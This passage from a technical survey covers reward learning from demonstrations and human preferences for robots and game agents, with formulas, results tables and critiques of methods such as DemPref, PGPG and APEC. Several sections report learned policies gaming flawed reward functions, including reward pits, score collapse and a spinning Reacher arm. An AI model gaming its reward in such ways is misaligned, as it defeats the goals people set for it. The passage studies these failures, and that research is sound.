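Jain and colleagues measure performance by regret, the average gap between the true score of the proposed trajectory and that of the best one. They assume that a correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap on average, apart from a shortfall $\xi_t$ in round $t$ if the correction is worse than that. After $T$ rounds, the expected regret is at most of the order of

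$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \bar{\xi}\right)$$

where $\bar{\xi}$ is the average shortfall. If each correction closes only a tenth of the gap, the $1/\sqrt{T}$ term counts ten times as much as it would for a user who always supplied the best trajectory, but it shrinks towards zero at the same rate. The average shortfall doesn't shrink if the user keeps making poor corrections, so the guarantee offers little protection against a consistent bias.

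In one study, five people each trained a Baxter robot on ten checkout tasks. They could click on a trajectory that looked better than the robot's first choice, or push the arm to move a point on its path. On average, a task took about three clicks, two pushes and 5.5 minutes, and people relied more on pushing for difficult tasks. They rated their final trajectories 3.8 out of 5 on average. Because the users decided when to stop, the study shows that they could quickly get a result they accepted, but it may not have been the best one available.

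A separate test used 1,300 trajectories that an expert had rated. The coactive method, which treated each correction only as an improvement on the previous trajectory, produced rankings that scored an average of 0.83 out of 1 over 20 rounds of feedback. A method that treated every correction as the best possible trajectory scored 0.46, worse than a planner with hand-written preferences (0.57). Its training examples contradicted one another because, when a user improved A to B and then B to C, it treated both B and C as the best.

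### A demonstration first, then comparisons

Coactive learning begins with whatever the planner proposes. Palan and colleagues begin with a human demonstration instead. Their method, DemPref, works as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task, usually once.
2. The program assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, favouring those that fit the demonstration.
3. It searches for two trajectories whose comparison is likely to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.
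4. The person chooses one of the two.
5. The program raises the probability of the weights that predicted this choice, lowers the others, and returns to step 3.

The comparisons can correct a misleading demonstration. In the earlier example, a careful driver's oversensitive steering led to a tight pass, which left the learner 82% sure that the driver was hasty. The program can then ask this driver to choose between the tight pass and the wide one. A careful person would choose the wide pass with a probability of 0.83, and a hasty person with a probability of 0.21, so that choice lowers the probability of "hasty" to 53%. A second such answer lowers it to 22%.

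Without the demonstration, a single answer would have lowered it to 20%. After three tight passes, four answers lower it only to 26%. In this example, a bad demonstration therefore adds about one question, and further demonstrations with the same fault add more.

DemPref's version of step 2 is cruder than this. It starts with all weights of length 1 or less equally probable, then updates them with

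$$P(w \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi}$$

where $\Phi$ is the sum of the demonstrations' features and $\beta$ is the assumed skill. Unlike the maximum-entropy model, this formula doesn't divide by a sum over the trajectories the person could have chosen. Weights become more probable simply by giving the demonstration a high total, even if they would give every other trajectory the same total. A feature that never varies should tell the learner nothing about preferences, but here it still affects the estimate.

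Even so, one demonstration greatly reduced the number of questions needed in simulation. Ten questions with a demonstration were as effective as 30 without one in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a task where a robot arm reaches for a goal. Three demonstrations worked better than one in Lunar Lander and, for the first few questions, in driving. They worked worse than one for the robot arm, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for it. But a program generated all these demonstrations by trying to maximise the true reward, so demonstrations from ordinary people may reduce the number of questions by less.

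An optional extension, iterated correction, makes DemPref more like coactive learning. The first question includes the demonstration as a third option beside the two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked one becomes the third option in the next question. This was most useful when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, ten such questions achieved more than 25 ordinary ones when the demonstration was poor, and about as much as 20 when it was good.

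Palan and colleagues also tested DemPref (without iterated correction) on a real robot arm. Fifteen people used a keyboard to teach it to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They then watched the robot perform in a rearranged scene.

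Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref than with inverse reinforcement learning, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Inverse reinforcement learning often gave too much weight to avoiding the block, and when the block was closer to the robot than in training, the arm sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. However, participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. None of them trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study shows that adding comparisons to demonstrations helped, but not how much the demonstrations contributed.

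### When to ask for a demonstration

Bıyık and colleagues later argued that demonstrations should come before comparisons. If $D$ is the demonstration and $q$ is the answer to a question, the information they provide about the weights is

$$I(w; D, q) = I(w; D) + I(w; q \mid D)$$

The first term is the same no matter when the demonstration takes place. The second is the information the answer adds to the demonstration, and the program can maximize it only if it sees the demonstration before choosing the question. This proves the point for a single question. Bıyık and colleagues extend the result to a series of questions, but that argument is less secure because choosing the most informative question each time doesn't guarantee the most informative series. In simulations of four tasks, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

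The result also assumes that people would give the same demonstration at any time. Someone who has watched the robot make mistakes might demonstrate exactly what it has failed to learn, as the people pushing Baxter's arm did. A later demonstration could then be worth more than an early one.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question has a threshold in bits of information, and the program stops when no remaining question is expected to provide more than its threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 bits, a question expected to provide 0.53 bits is worth asking, but one expected to provide 0.15 is not. The designer still has to set the thresholds by deciding how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

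### Demonstrations and preferences in Atari games

DemPref needs a list of features. A year earlier, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had combined demonstrations and preferences without one, in a system that learned directly from the screen images of nine video games. A policy first learned to imitate an expert game tester. It then played by itself while a labeller compared 1.7-second clips of its play. A neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons, and the policy trained on that reward function while continuing to learn from the demonstrations. In most experiments, the labeller was a program with access to the game's score.

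Demonstrations were most valuable in games where a beginner almost never scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, 6,800 labels without demonstrations produced no progress. Providing those labels would take a person about nine hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume, 750 labels an hour. The five demonstrations that made progress possible lasted about 20 minutes in total. With demonstrations and about 1,000 labels, the system beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

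However, demonstrations made the results worse in Enduro, where the human played relatively poorly. In one version of the system, a program also labelled clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the policy's early play. These automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, all of which are hard to explore. They hurt in Breakout because the demonstrators never sent the ball behind the wall, a tactic that scores many points.

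Labels from human contractors gave worse results overall than scripted labels. Results were similar in most games and better in Beam Rider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Experiments with deliberate errors suggested that this error rate seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

Another cause was that the contractors tried to encourage behaviour they thought would help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became too passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points, so the policy could sometimes do better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. They also preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward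 pits" that trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour.

A reward pit can form even when each label is reasonable for the clip it describes. Suppose contractors prefer clips in which a character walks towards a door, and the learned reward function gives 0.1 points for each step towards it and 3 points for going through. If steps away from the door carry no penalty, a policy that paces back and forth for 100 steps earns 5 points, more than it would earn by going through.

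The comparison favoured the scripted labeller, because the game's score both determined its labels and measured success. A person who dislikes seeing the character die isn't making a mistake, even if the game doesn't penalise it. The comparison also used only one training run per game with human labels, compared with three for the scripted labeller. But a difference in taste can't explain the reward pits, since the contractors presumably didn't want the policy to get stuck.

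Ibarz and colleagues also took reward functions from successful runs and trained new policies on them without further labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policies exploited flaws in the learned reward, and their game scores collapsed while the learned reward kept rising. Such exploitation didn't persist when labelling continued, because the labeller could mark down the new behaviour. A lack of later labels also caused the endless volleys of Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent.

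### Learning from bad data before asking anyone

At the start of preference learning, a policy usually moves more or less at random, and a person may have to choose between two clips of flailing. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, avoid wasting labels on such clips. Their method, suboptimal data pre-training (SDP), has two phases before anyone labels anything:

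1. A program records random behaviour, 50,000 steps in the main experiments, and labels every step with the lowest possible reward, such as zero. The reward function then trains to reproduce these labels.
2. The policy receives the same steps as experience and practises briefly, so that the first trajectories a person sees are unlike the original random ones.

Many of the zeros are slightly wrong. For example, a random movement may bring a robot's hand closer to a drawer handle. Muslimani and Taylor found that this introduced little bias, because the behaviour really was poor. But the labels can't show what good behaviour looks like, since a reward of zero everywhere would fit them perfectly. Without the labels, bad behaviour would start with random scores, and the policy might pursue the high ones until a person corrected them. In a simulated walking task, using both phases worked better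 than using either alone.

The researchers tested four preference-learning algorithms with and without SDP on nine simulated robot tasks, using a scripted labeller and the same number of labels in both conditions. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 tests and made no significant difference in the other 13. In further tests, the labeller rated single clips instead of comparing pairs. With as few as 60 ratings, SDP's final performance was comparable to that of a policy trained on the true reward.

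SDP also helped when the feedback came from people. Sixteen participants taught simulated robots to swing up a pendulum or balance a pole on a cart, using 40 or 48 comparisons. In each task, SDP significantly improved either final performance or learning speed over the same algorithm without it.

In three tests, SDP did about as well with bad data from partly trained policies for a related task, such as standing instead of walking, as with random data from the same task. But the method needs behaviour that is bad almost all the time. On an empty, straight road, a car with slightly random steering may drive acceptably for several seconds, and SDP would label those seconds as worthless.

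### Many trajectories from a few demonstrations

A program can also turn a few human demonstrations into many synthetic ones. *MimicGen* (2023) describes a system that adapts human demonstrations to new object arrangements, objects and robot arms. The system turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 synthetic ones across 18 tasks. Policies trained on 200 synthetic demonstrations generated from ten human ones performed about as well as policies trained on 200 human demonstrations.

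The extra demonstrations cover more scenes, but they contain no new information about what people want. If all ten people carry a mug over a laptop, the generated demonstrations will probably show the same thing. *MimicGen*'s output has to be good because it is used to train policies that copy it, but a failed adaptation could still be useful as the worse trajectory in a comparison.

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, use demonstrations to generate comparisons instead. Their method, PGPG, lets a partly trained policy attempt a task many times and labels segments of these attempts by how far they advance through the stages of a human demonstration. It first measures how closely the image at time $t$ of an attempt matches image $j$ of the demonstration. The match, $P(t, j)$, is between 0 and 1. It then calculates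 how well the attempt has covered the first $j$ images in order:

$$C(t, j) = \text{the larger of } C(t-1, j) \text{ and } P(t, j) \times C(t, j-1)$$

Progress at time $t$ is the coverage of every image before the last, multiplied by the match with the last image. Suppose a demonstration has three images, which show a robot reaching for a cup, grasping it and lifting it. An attempt that matches them in order at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a progress score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. If the robot misses the grasp and the second match is only 0.1, the score falls to about 0.08, even if the last image still matches at 0.9.

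PGPG scores a segment by its gain in progress, from just before it starts to its end. Adding up the progress at every step would favour segments from late in an attempt, even if nothing happened in them. A robot that sits still for ten steps with progress at 0.8 would get a total of 8, while one that advanced steadily from 0.1 to 0.6 would get about 3.5. By gain, the first segment scores 0 and the second 0.5. On Lift, a task in which a robot lifts a cube, switching from totals to gains raised the success rate from 32% to 96.7%.

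Because people may do a task in different ways, PGPG calculates the gain against several demonstrations and keeps the highest. It discards pairs with similar scores and labels the higher-scoring segment in each remaining pair as preferred. The policy then trains on these labels without a separate reward function. Training makes the actions in preferred segments more probable and those in rejected segments less probable, relative to the original policy.

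Luu and colleagues varied the number of human demonstrations that they mixed with 500 of the policy's own attempts. The other two tasks in this test were putting a can in a bin (Can) and placing a square nut on a rod (Square):

| Demonstrations in the mix | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PGPG | 44.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| 0 | 32.7% | 64.7% | 51.3% |
| 40 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 56.7% |
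| 120 | 96.7% | 89.3% | 72.0% |

In the row for zero, PGPG still used 10 to 40 demonstrations as references for the labels, so the row doesn't show learning without human data. Even with those labels, the policy got worse at Lift when it trained only on its own attempts. Adding 40 demonstrations to the training data gave nearly all the benefit on Lift and Can, while performance on Square kept improving with more.

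The quality of the automatic labels also affected the success rate. When the reward model Robometer supplied the labels instead, the rate was similar on Can (85.3%) but only 38.7% on Lift and 40.0% on Square.

PGPG also worked with much less data on a large pretrained robot model that follows written instructions. With five demonstrations and 20 of the model's own attempts for each of ten household tasks, it raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%. Cloning the demonstrations and the successful attempts reached 64.8%, although that method used success labels from the simulator. PGPG didn't help with putting two moka pots on a stove. None of the model's 20 attempts at that task had succeeded, and the model's success rate after PGPG was 1.3%.

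Luu and colleagues warn that PGPG may be inaccurate when the robot has to undo some of its progress or when objects block the camera. A more basic limitation is that the labels measure progress along the demonstrators' route, so they can't show that people want something different from what they demonstrated. This may not matter for a task like lifting a cube. But some students in Basu and colleagues' driving simulator preferred a style other than their own, and labels based on their own driving would have favored the wrong style.

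## Which behaviour and situations each source covers

A preference label can show how much people value something only if the two trajectories differ in it. Suppose a simulator generates 10,000 streets with different weather, traffic and cyclists, and five very different controllers drive through each one. If a safety rule makes every controller pass cyclists at exactly 1.5 metres, no number of comparisons will show how much people value clearance.

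These data cover scenes and behaviours very well, but they cover feature differences poorly. A feature difference is the amount by which the two trajectories in a pair differ in a feature such as progress or clearance. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry formula depends on the trajectories only through these differences, so they alone determine which weights a learner can recover. Two datasets with the same differences and labels lead to the same weights, even if one comes from city streets and the other from an empty car park.

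### The matrix of feature differences

For pair $i$, let $x_i$ be the list of feature totals for trajectory B minus the list for trajectory A. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, summarise the coverage of $n$ pairs in a matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top$$

With two features, and differences of $p$ in progress and $c$ in clearance, its entries are averages over the pairs:

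$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \text{average of } p^2 & \text{average of } pc \\ \text{average of } pc & \text{average of } c^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $w^*$ be the true weights and $\hat{w}$ the weights that fit the labels best. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat{w}-w^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat{w}-w^*)} \leq C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap, taken over the pairs in the data. Four times as many labels halve the bound. But an error in the weights that doesn't affect any of these gaps contributes nothing to the left side, so the bound places no limit on it.

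Suppose every trajectory has the same clearance, and three pairs differ in progress by 0.4, −0.3 and 0.5. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.167 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The reward gap in each pair is the progress weight times the difference in progress, regardless of the clearance weight. If the person always prefers more progress, the learner can conclude that the progress weight is positive, which leaves half the circle of possible weights. That half includes weights that make clearance ten times as important as progress, irrelevant, or harmful. More pairs of this kind would only add to the top left entry.

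Coverage can also be weak without being zero. The clumsy controller described earlier, whose worse runs made less progress and left less clearance, gave differences of (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4). Consider two equally large errors in the weights. One raises both weights by the same amount, and the other raises the progress weight and lowers the clearance weight. The squared error in the predicted gaps is 49 times smaller for the second, so the learner needs 49 times as many labels to pin down the trade-off as precisely as the overall value of the two features. (If every label were correct, further labels on the same two pairs would add nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry model they do help, because the share of people who choose B shows how large the gap is.)

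The matrix exaggerates the value of very unequal pairs. A huge difference in clearance adds a large number to the matrix, but the label may give the learner very little information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) explains that a label has almost no effect on the estimate when one trajectory is far better than the other, because the answer was nearly certain in advance. A label's information is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of preferring B. This product is 0.25 when the totals are equal and about 0.007 when they differ by 5 points.

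In principle, good coverage doesn't require many trajectories. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which comparisons among $p + 1$ trajectories determine a linear reward with $p$ features, if the comparisons measure how strongly people prefer one trajectory to another. With two features, this means three trajectories that don't lie on a straight line when plotted by progress and clearance, so they can't all have equal clearance. According to the paper, real datasets need many more comparisons because people usually don't know whether the true reward is linear or which comparisons would satisfy the condition.

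*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces EARS, a method that learns reward weights without any real scenes or behaviour. A language model proposes a few features and a likely range for each. A program then generates "trajectories", each of which is a set of random feature totals. It requests a preference on the pair for which the plausible reward functions differ most, considering only pairs that differ in at most two features.

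The researchers tested EARS on setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and controlling a fleet of automated cars on a highway. With a scripted labeller, EARS needed far fewer labels than a standard method that learned from real trajectories. It also tended to match or beat a method that learned to rank real trajectories by their totals. This is good evidence that a learner can recover a reward function from feature differences alone, but the comparison was uneven. EARS chose its pairs, while the other methods received random ones and had to fit more flexible models. The labeller for invented trajectories was also fitted to the true ranking of the 500 real trajectories used in the test. No people took part, so it isn't known whether people could judge combinations of features that no real car could produce.

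Scenes and behaviours still matter because they produce the feature differences in real data, so CRED searches over both. They matter more if the reward isn't a weighted sum of known features. If the features come from an uncertain estimate of the state, such as a guess at a hidden cyclist's position, more labels won't correct that estimate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separates this source of error from the statistical error that extra labels reduce.

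### What experts and random controllers leave out

Experts tend to vary least in the features they care about most. A driver who thinks clearance is vital may leave between 1.5 and 1.6 metres on every pass, while varying speed freely. Comparing this driver's trajectories with each other would reveal much more about speed than about clearance. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer more about clearance, because it treats the close passes the driver could have made as rejected alternatives.

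Experts also avoid mistakes, so they seldom show how to recover from one. A driver who stays in the middle of the lane never demonstrates the return from its edge, and ordinary driving logs contain few near-crashes. Behavioural cloning therefore has little to copy after an error. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) notes that cloning often needs expert data covering a broad range of states and actions, and calls such data prohibitively expensive for many real uses. A preference learner needs some trajectories in which the car drifts and returns, well or badly, but these don't have to come from an expert.

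Random controllers mostly drift and rarely show skilled behaviour. If a task has five stages and random motion completes each with a probability of one in ten, it completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts on average. Features that matter only near the end, such as how gently a robot puts down a glass, have the same value in nearly every trajectory. A learner could infer from these data that approaching the glass is good, but not how to put it down.

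### Pairs from different stages of training

Adding noise to a competent policy, as D-REX does, produces some of the behaviour between random and expert, but every trajectory comes from a disturbed version of the same policy. *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gets more variety from adversarial imitation learning, the family of methods that includes AIRL. These methods alternate between training a discriminator to identify the policy's trajectories and training the policy to produce trajectories that the discriminator misclassifies (*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, 2020).

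A simulated walker might fall over early in this process, shuffle later, and eventually walk much like the demonstrator. The method, APEC, chooses pairs of policies from widely separated stages and labels the later policy's trajectories as better. It uses widely separated stages because policies from neighbouring stages may not differ reliably in quality. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the chosen pairs are in the right order.

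Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested APEC on eight simulated control tasks, some with exact measurements as inputs and some with camera images. APEC consistently produced preferences with broader coverage than the baseline methods did. The reward functions trained on these preferences agreed more closely with the true rewards and led to better policies.

APEC needs only a set of suboptimal demonstrations, not an agent that trains on the true reward, as in T-REX's experiments. But like D-REX, it will probably treat a demonstrator's consistent faults as improvements.

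The stages may also be less varied than they seem. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *DPAIL* that adversarial imitation often reduces people's different strategies to a single one. If every feature improves together during training, pairs of early and late trajectories, like the (0.4, 0.3) pairs above, reveal little about trade-offs. APEC's results suggest that this didn't prevent useful learning in the eight tasks, where the aim was mostly to perform a movement well, but preferences about driving style might be harder to learn.

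### Many ways to succeed

When a policy will copy the data, broad coverage is useful only if the behaviour is good. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find many successful ways of doing four tasks with a robot arm: putting a banana in a bowl, stacking two cubes, and inserting each of two differently shaped pegs.

Starting from scratch would rarely produce a success, so training begins near the end of 20 human demonstrations, where the robot has only to finish the task. As it improves, the starting point moves back. For each attempt, a program also draws a random "skill" $z$, a list of three numbers, and the policy receives the reward

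$$r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, y\, [\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)] \cdot z$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned function that maps each state to a point in a three-dimensional space, and the policy gets more reward for moving through that space in the direction of $z$. Different values of $z$ therefore encourage different routes. The term $y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the policy gets no extra reward for finding new ways to fail. Without $y$, the policy never learned the task.

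The researchers compared the resulting data with several alternatives. Each generated dataset had 3,000 successful demonstrations, while the human dataset had only the original 20. They trained the same large pretrained robot model on each, and the table gives averages across the four tasks:

| Training data | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Time per success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
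| Human demonstrations | 2% | 0% | Too few successes |
| Human demonstrations adapted to new scenes (MimicGen) | 39% | 24% | 15.5 s |
| Adapted demonstrations with altered movements (PGDG) | 29% | 25% | 16.7 s |
| Reinforcement learning without the diversity reward | 40% | 39% | 5.3 s |
| DiscoDemo | 62% | 78% | 6.6 s |

Policies trained on adapted human data repeated some of the demonstrators' detours, such as a roundabout path to the banana. Reinforcement learning produced shorter demonstrations and faster policies. However, the human dataset was 150 times smaller than the others, so its poor result shows very little about human demonstrations in general.

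Park and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct trajectories in a set. For example, a set with ten copies each of two completely different trajectories scores 2. They called the score "diversity" when they computed it on successful attempts from one fixed scene, and "coverage" when they computed it on a sample from the whole dataset. DiscoDemo had the highest average on both, although PGDG scored higher on cube stacking.

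Across the seven generated datasets, average success had a rank correlation of 0.50 with coverage of the whole dataset and 0.39 with diversity within one scene, but seven datasets are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. Coverage also cannot fully explain the results, since reinforcement learning without the diversity reward produced narrow data and still came second. PGDG kept several variants of each adapted demonstration and so included fewer distinct scenes than MimicGen, which may be why it did worse in simulation.

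Increasing $\alpha$ continued to make the behaviour more diverse, but average success peaked at an intermediate value because the robot then completed the task less reliably. Demonstrations of diverse successes didn't remove the need for examples of recovery. The final policies improved further when the researchers added data in which noise disturbed the robot but the recorded action was the one it should have taken, and, separately, when they added data correcting the trained policy's own mistakes.

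Before training on the data, the researchers discarded every failure and every success with excessive contact forces. Even after the robot had trained with a penalty for such contact, only about half of its successful banana attempts passed this filter. The filter is sensible for data that a policy will copy, but it would be a mistake for comparisons about how much force people will tolerate. No remaining trajectory has a contact force above 50 newtons, so, as with a fixed clearance, comparisons among them couldn't show how much worse 80 newtons would be.

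### When a policy leaves the range of its preferences

Researchers often collect all the labels in advance, on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, so that annotators don't have to wait while a policy trains. The policy may then visit states unlike any in the recordings. The reward function still gives those states a score, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the data don't determine what that score should be.

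*Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (Zhang, Bao and Kashima, 2024) illustrates this with Pusher, a task in which a simulated arm pushes a cylinder to a target. In the recordings, the arm is usually at the cylinder, whereas an untrained policy moves it around elsewhere. The policy first has to learn that being close to the cylinder matters, but the arm's distance from it probably varies too little in the recordings for the labels to show this.

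Their remedy is to add "virtual preferences", which compare the policy's current behaviour with the recordings. At first, a program labels every recorded state and action $x$ as better than the policy's own $x'$. This gives the reward function some evidence about wherever the policy happens to be, and the evidence changes as the policy does. But the recordings are suboptimal, so the labels become wrong once the policy improves. The method therefore estimates the reliability $\rho$ of each label:

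$$P(x \succ x') = \rho\,\sigma(r(x)-r(x')) + (1-\rho)\,\sigma(r(x')-r(x))$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the policy's action has a reward 2 points higher than the recorded one. If $\rho$ is 1, a label in favour of the recording adds 2.13 to the loss and pushes the reward function hard in the wrong direction. If $\rho$ is 0.1, it adds only 0.22.

The researchers used recordings from policies that had reached 20% of full performance, with 1,225 labels from a scripted labeller. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 that of a policy fully trained on the true reward:

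| Task | Recordings | Offline labels only | With virtual labels | With virtual labels and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | −4.23 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

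With offline labels alone, the Pusher policy did far worse than random movement. The learned reward function also failed to rank the policy's early trajectories correctly on Pusher and Ant, which supports the explanation that the policy had left the range of the data. With virtual labels but without reliability, the policy mostly learned to match the recordings, which is expected if every label favours them. The full method beat offline labels alone on six of the seven tasks, but on only four with 300 labels.

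The full method also began by cloning the recordings, which keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour from the start. Cloning alone can't explain the gain on Pusher, where another method that combined cloning with offline preferences scored −4.55. Using better recordings, half of them from policies at 50% of full performance, didn't solve the problem either. With offline labels alone, the score fell to −5.26 on Pusher and barely changed on Ant.

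Another remedy is to make the policy pessimistic about behaviour that the labels barely cover. An option that appears in only one comparison may win it by luck and receive a very high estimated reward, and a policy that maximises estimated reward will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which such a policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels there are. Lowering the estimates for poorly covered options makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, if the data cover good behaviour well enough. Earlier methods with this kind of guarantee required too much computation to be practical. Kang and Oh (2025) developed a more efficient one, which treats training as a game between the policy and a model.

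Pessimism protects a policy from gaps in the data but doesn't fill them. If no car in the recorded drives passes a cyclist with more than a metre of clearance, a policy trained with pessimism will tend to avoid wider passes, even if everyone would prefer them.

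## Errors and biases passed on by machines and by people

A learner can pick up misleading patterns even from data with broad coverage. Suppose a planner passes cyclists at many distances, but always brakes before a wide pass and never before a tight one. People prefer the wide passes, and every label is correct. A reward function that gives points for clearance fits these labels perfectly, but so does one that gives points for braking. A policy trained on the braking reward might brake repeatedly without leaving the cyclist any more room.

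Collecting more labels on the planner's trajectories won't separate braking from clearance. That takes more varied trajectories, but they won't correct mistakes in the labels. If the camera angle makes tight passes look wide, people will choose the wrong trajectory however varied the driving is.

### Correct labels, wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* shows how badly a learner can go wrong even when every label is correct. Its main experiments cover three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers took 324 trajectories from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action and labelled all 52,326 possible pairs from the true reward. They tested the learned reward function on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories,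 then trained a policy on it:

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward functions scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. On Reacher, the learned reward function gave 45.0 points to the policy trained on it and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward.

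In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The gap between spoon and mouth is counted here as negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. For spoons at −20, −5 and 0 cm, "a higher number is better" gives the same ranking as "closer to zero is better". The two rules give different rankings only when positions behind the mouth, such as +10 cm, are included, and the trajectories rarely reached those. The learned reward function favoured higher numbers, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

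On Reacher, good trajectories happened to rotate the joints slightly faster, and the reward function gave a small bonus for this. The policy then folded the arm and spun it much faster than in the training data, which earned more reward from the bonus than it could get by reaching the target. The accuracy test did not reveal either problem because the test trajectories came from the same controller as the training data and had the same patterns.

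More data helped in some tasks. Increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at itch scratching never rose above about 1%. The researchers also tried removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and rotation speeds. This greatly improved results on Reacher but not on feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward function needs.

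Removing too much information can also hurt performance. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward led to 97% success, hiding information about the food cut success to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

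The researchers also penalised the policy for straying from the training data, but this made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well.

HalfCheetah was a partial exception. With 7,140 or more labels, its learned reward function roughly matched the true one, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX and D-REX did well on the same robot, so their success there may not carry over to tasks where a good trajectory must meet several conditions at once.

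### Separating the cue from the cause

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid worlds, each with a deliberate false cue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If every good trajectory goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, and a policy can earn the learned reward by standing still anywhere. In the other three, the cue is the usual position of the goal or door, or the usual colour of a key, and it holds in 90% of training scenes.

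The results depended mainly on how often a training run learned the false cue. In a water task with lava to avoid, standard preference learning scored an average of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Choosing pairs by information gain raised the average to 13.3, but in an empty grid it scored 7.3, against 12.9 for the standard method.

The researchers' method uses information gain to choose a trajectory, then inserts it into a full ranking of those already chosen. Each placement produces labels comparing the new trajectory with every other one in the ranking. This method scored 17.7 in the lava task with a standard deviation of only 2.0, and it had the highest average in five of the six tasks. With five runs per task, the statistical evidence is modest. The researchers also kept label errors rare, but one wrong answer during sorting could misplace a trajectory and produce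 many wrong labels.

A person can also identify the cause directly by giving a reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tests this with two cubes of different sizes and colours. For each task, the researchers trained one controller to handle the larger cube and another to handle the smaller one, and always labelled the larger-cube controller as better. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin or push it. In the test, the colours were swapped.

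Each label came with the reason that "the cube is larger". A language model turns this reason into a direction $\psi$ in the space the learner uses to represent trajectories. The method then splits the representation $\phi$ of each trajectory into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

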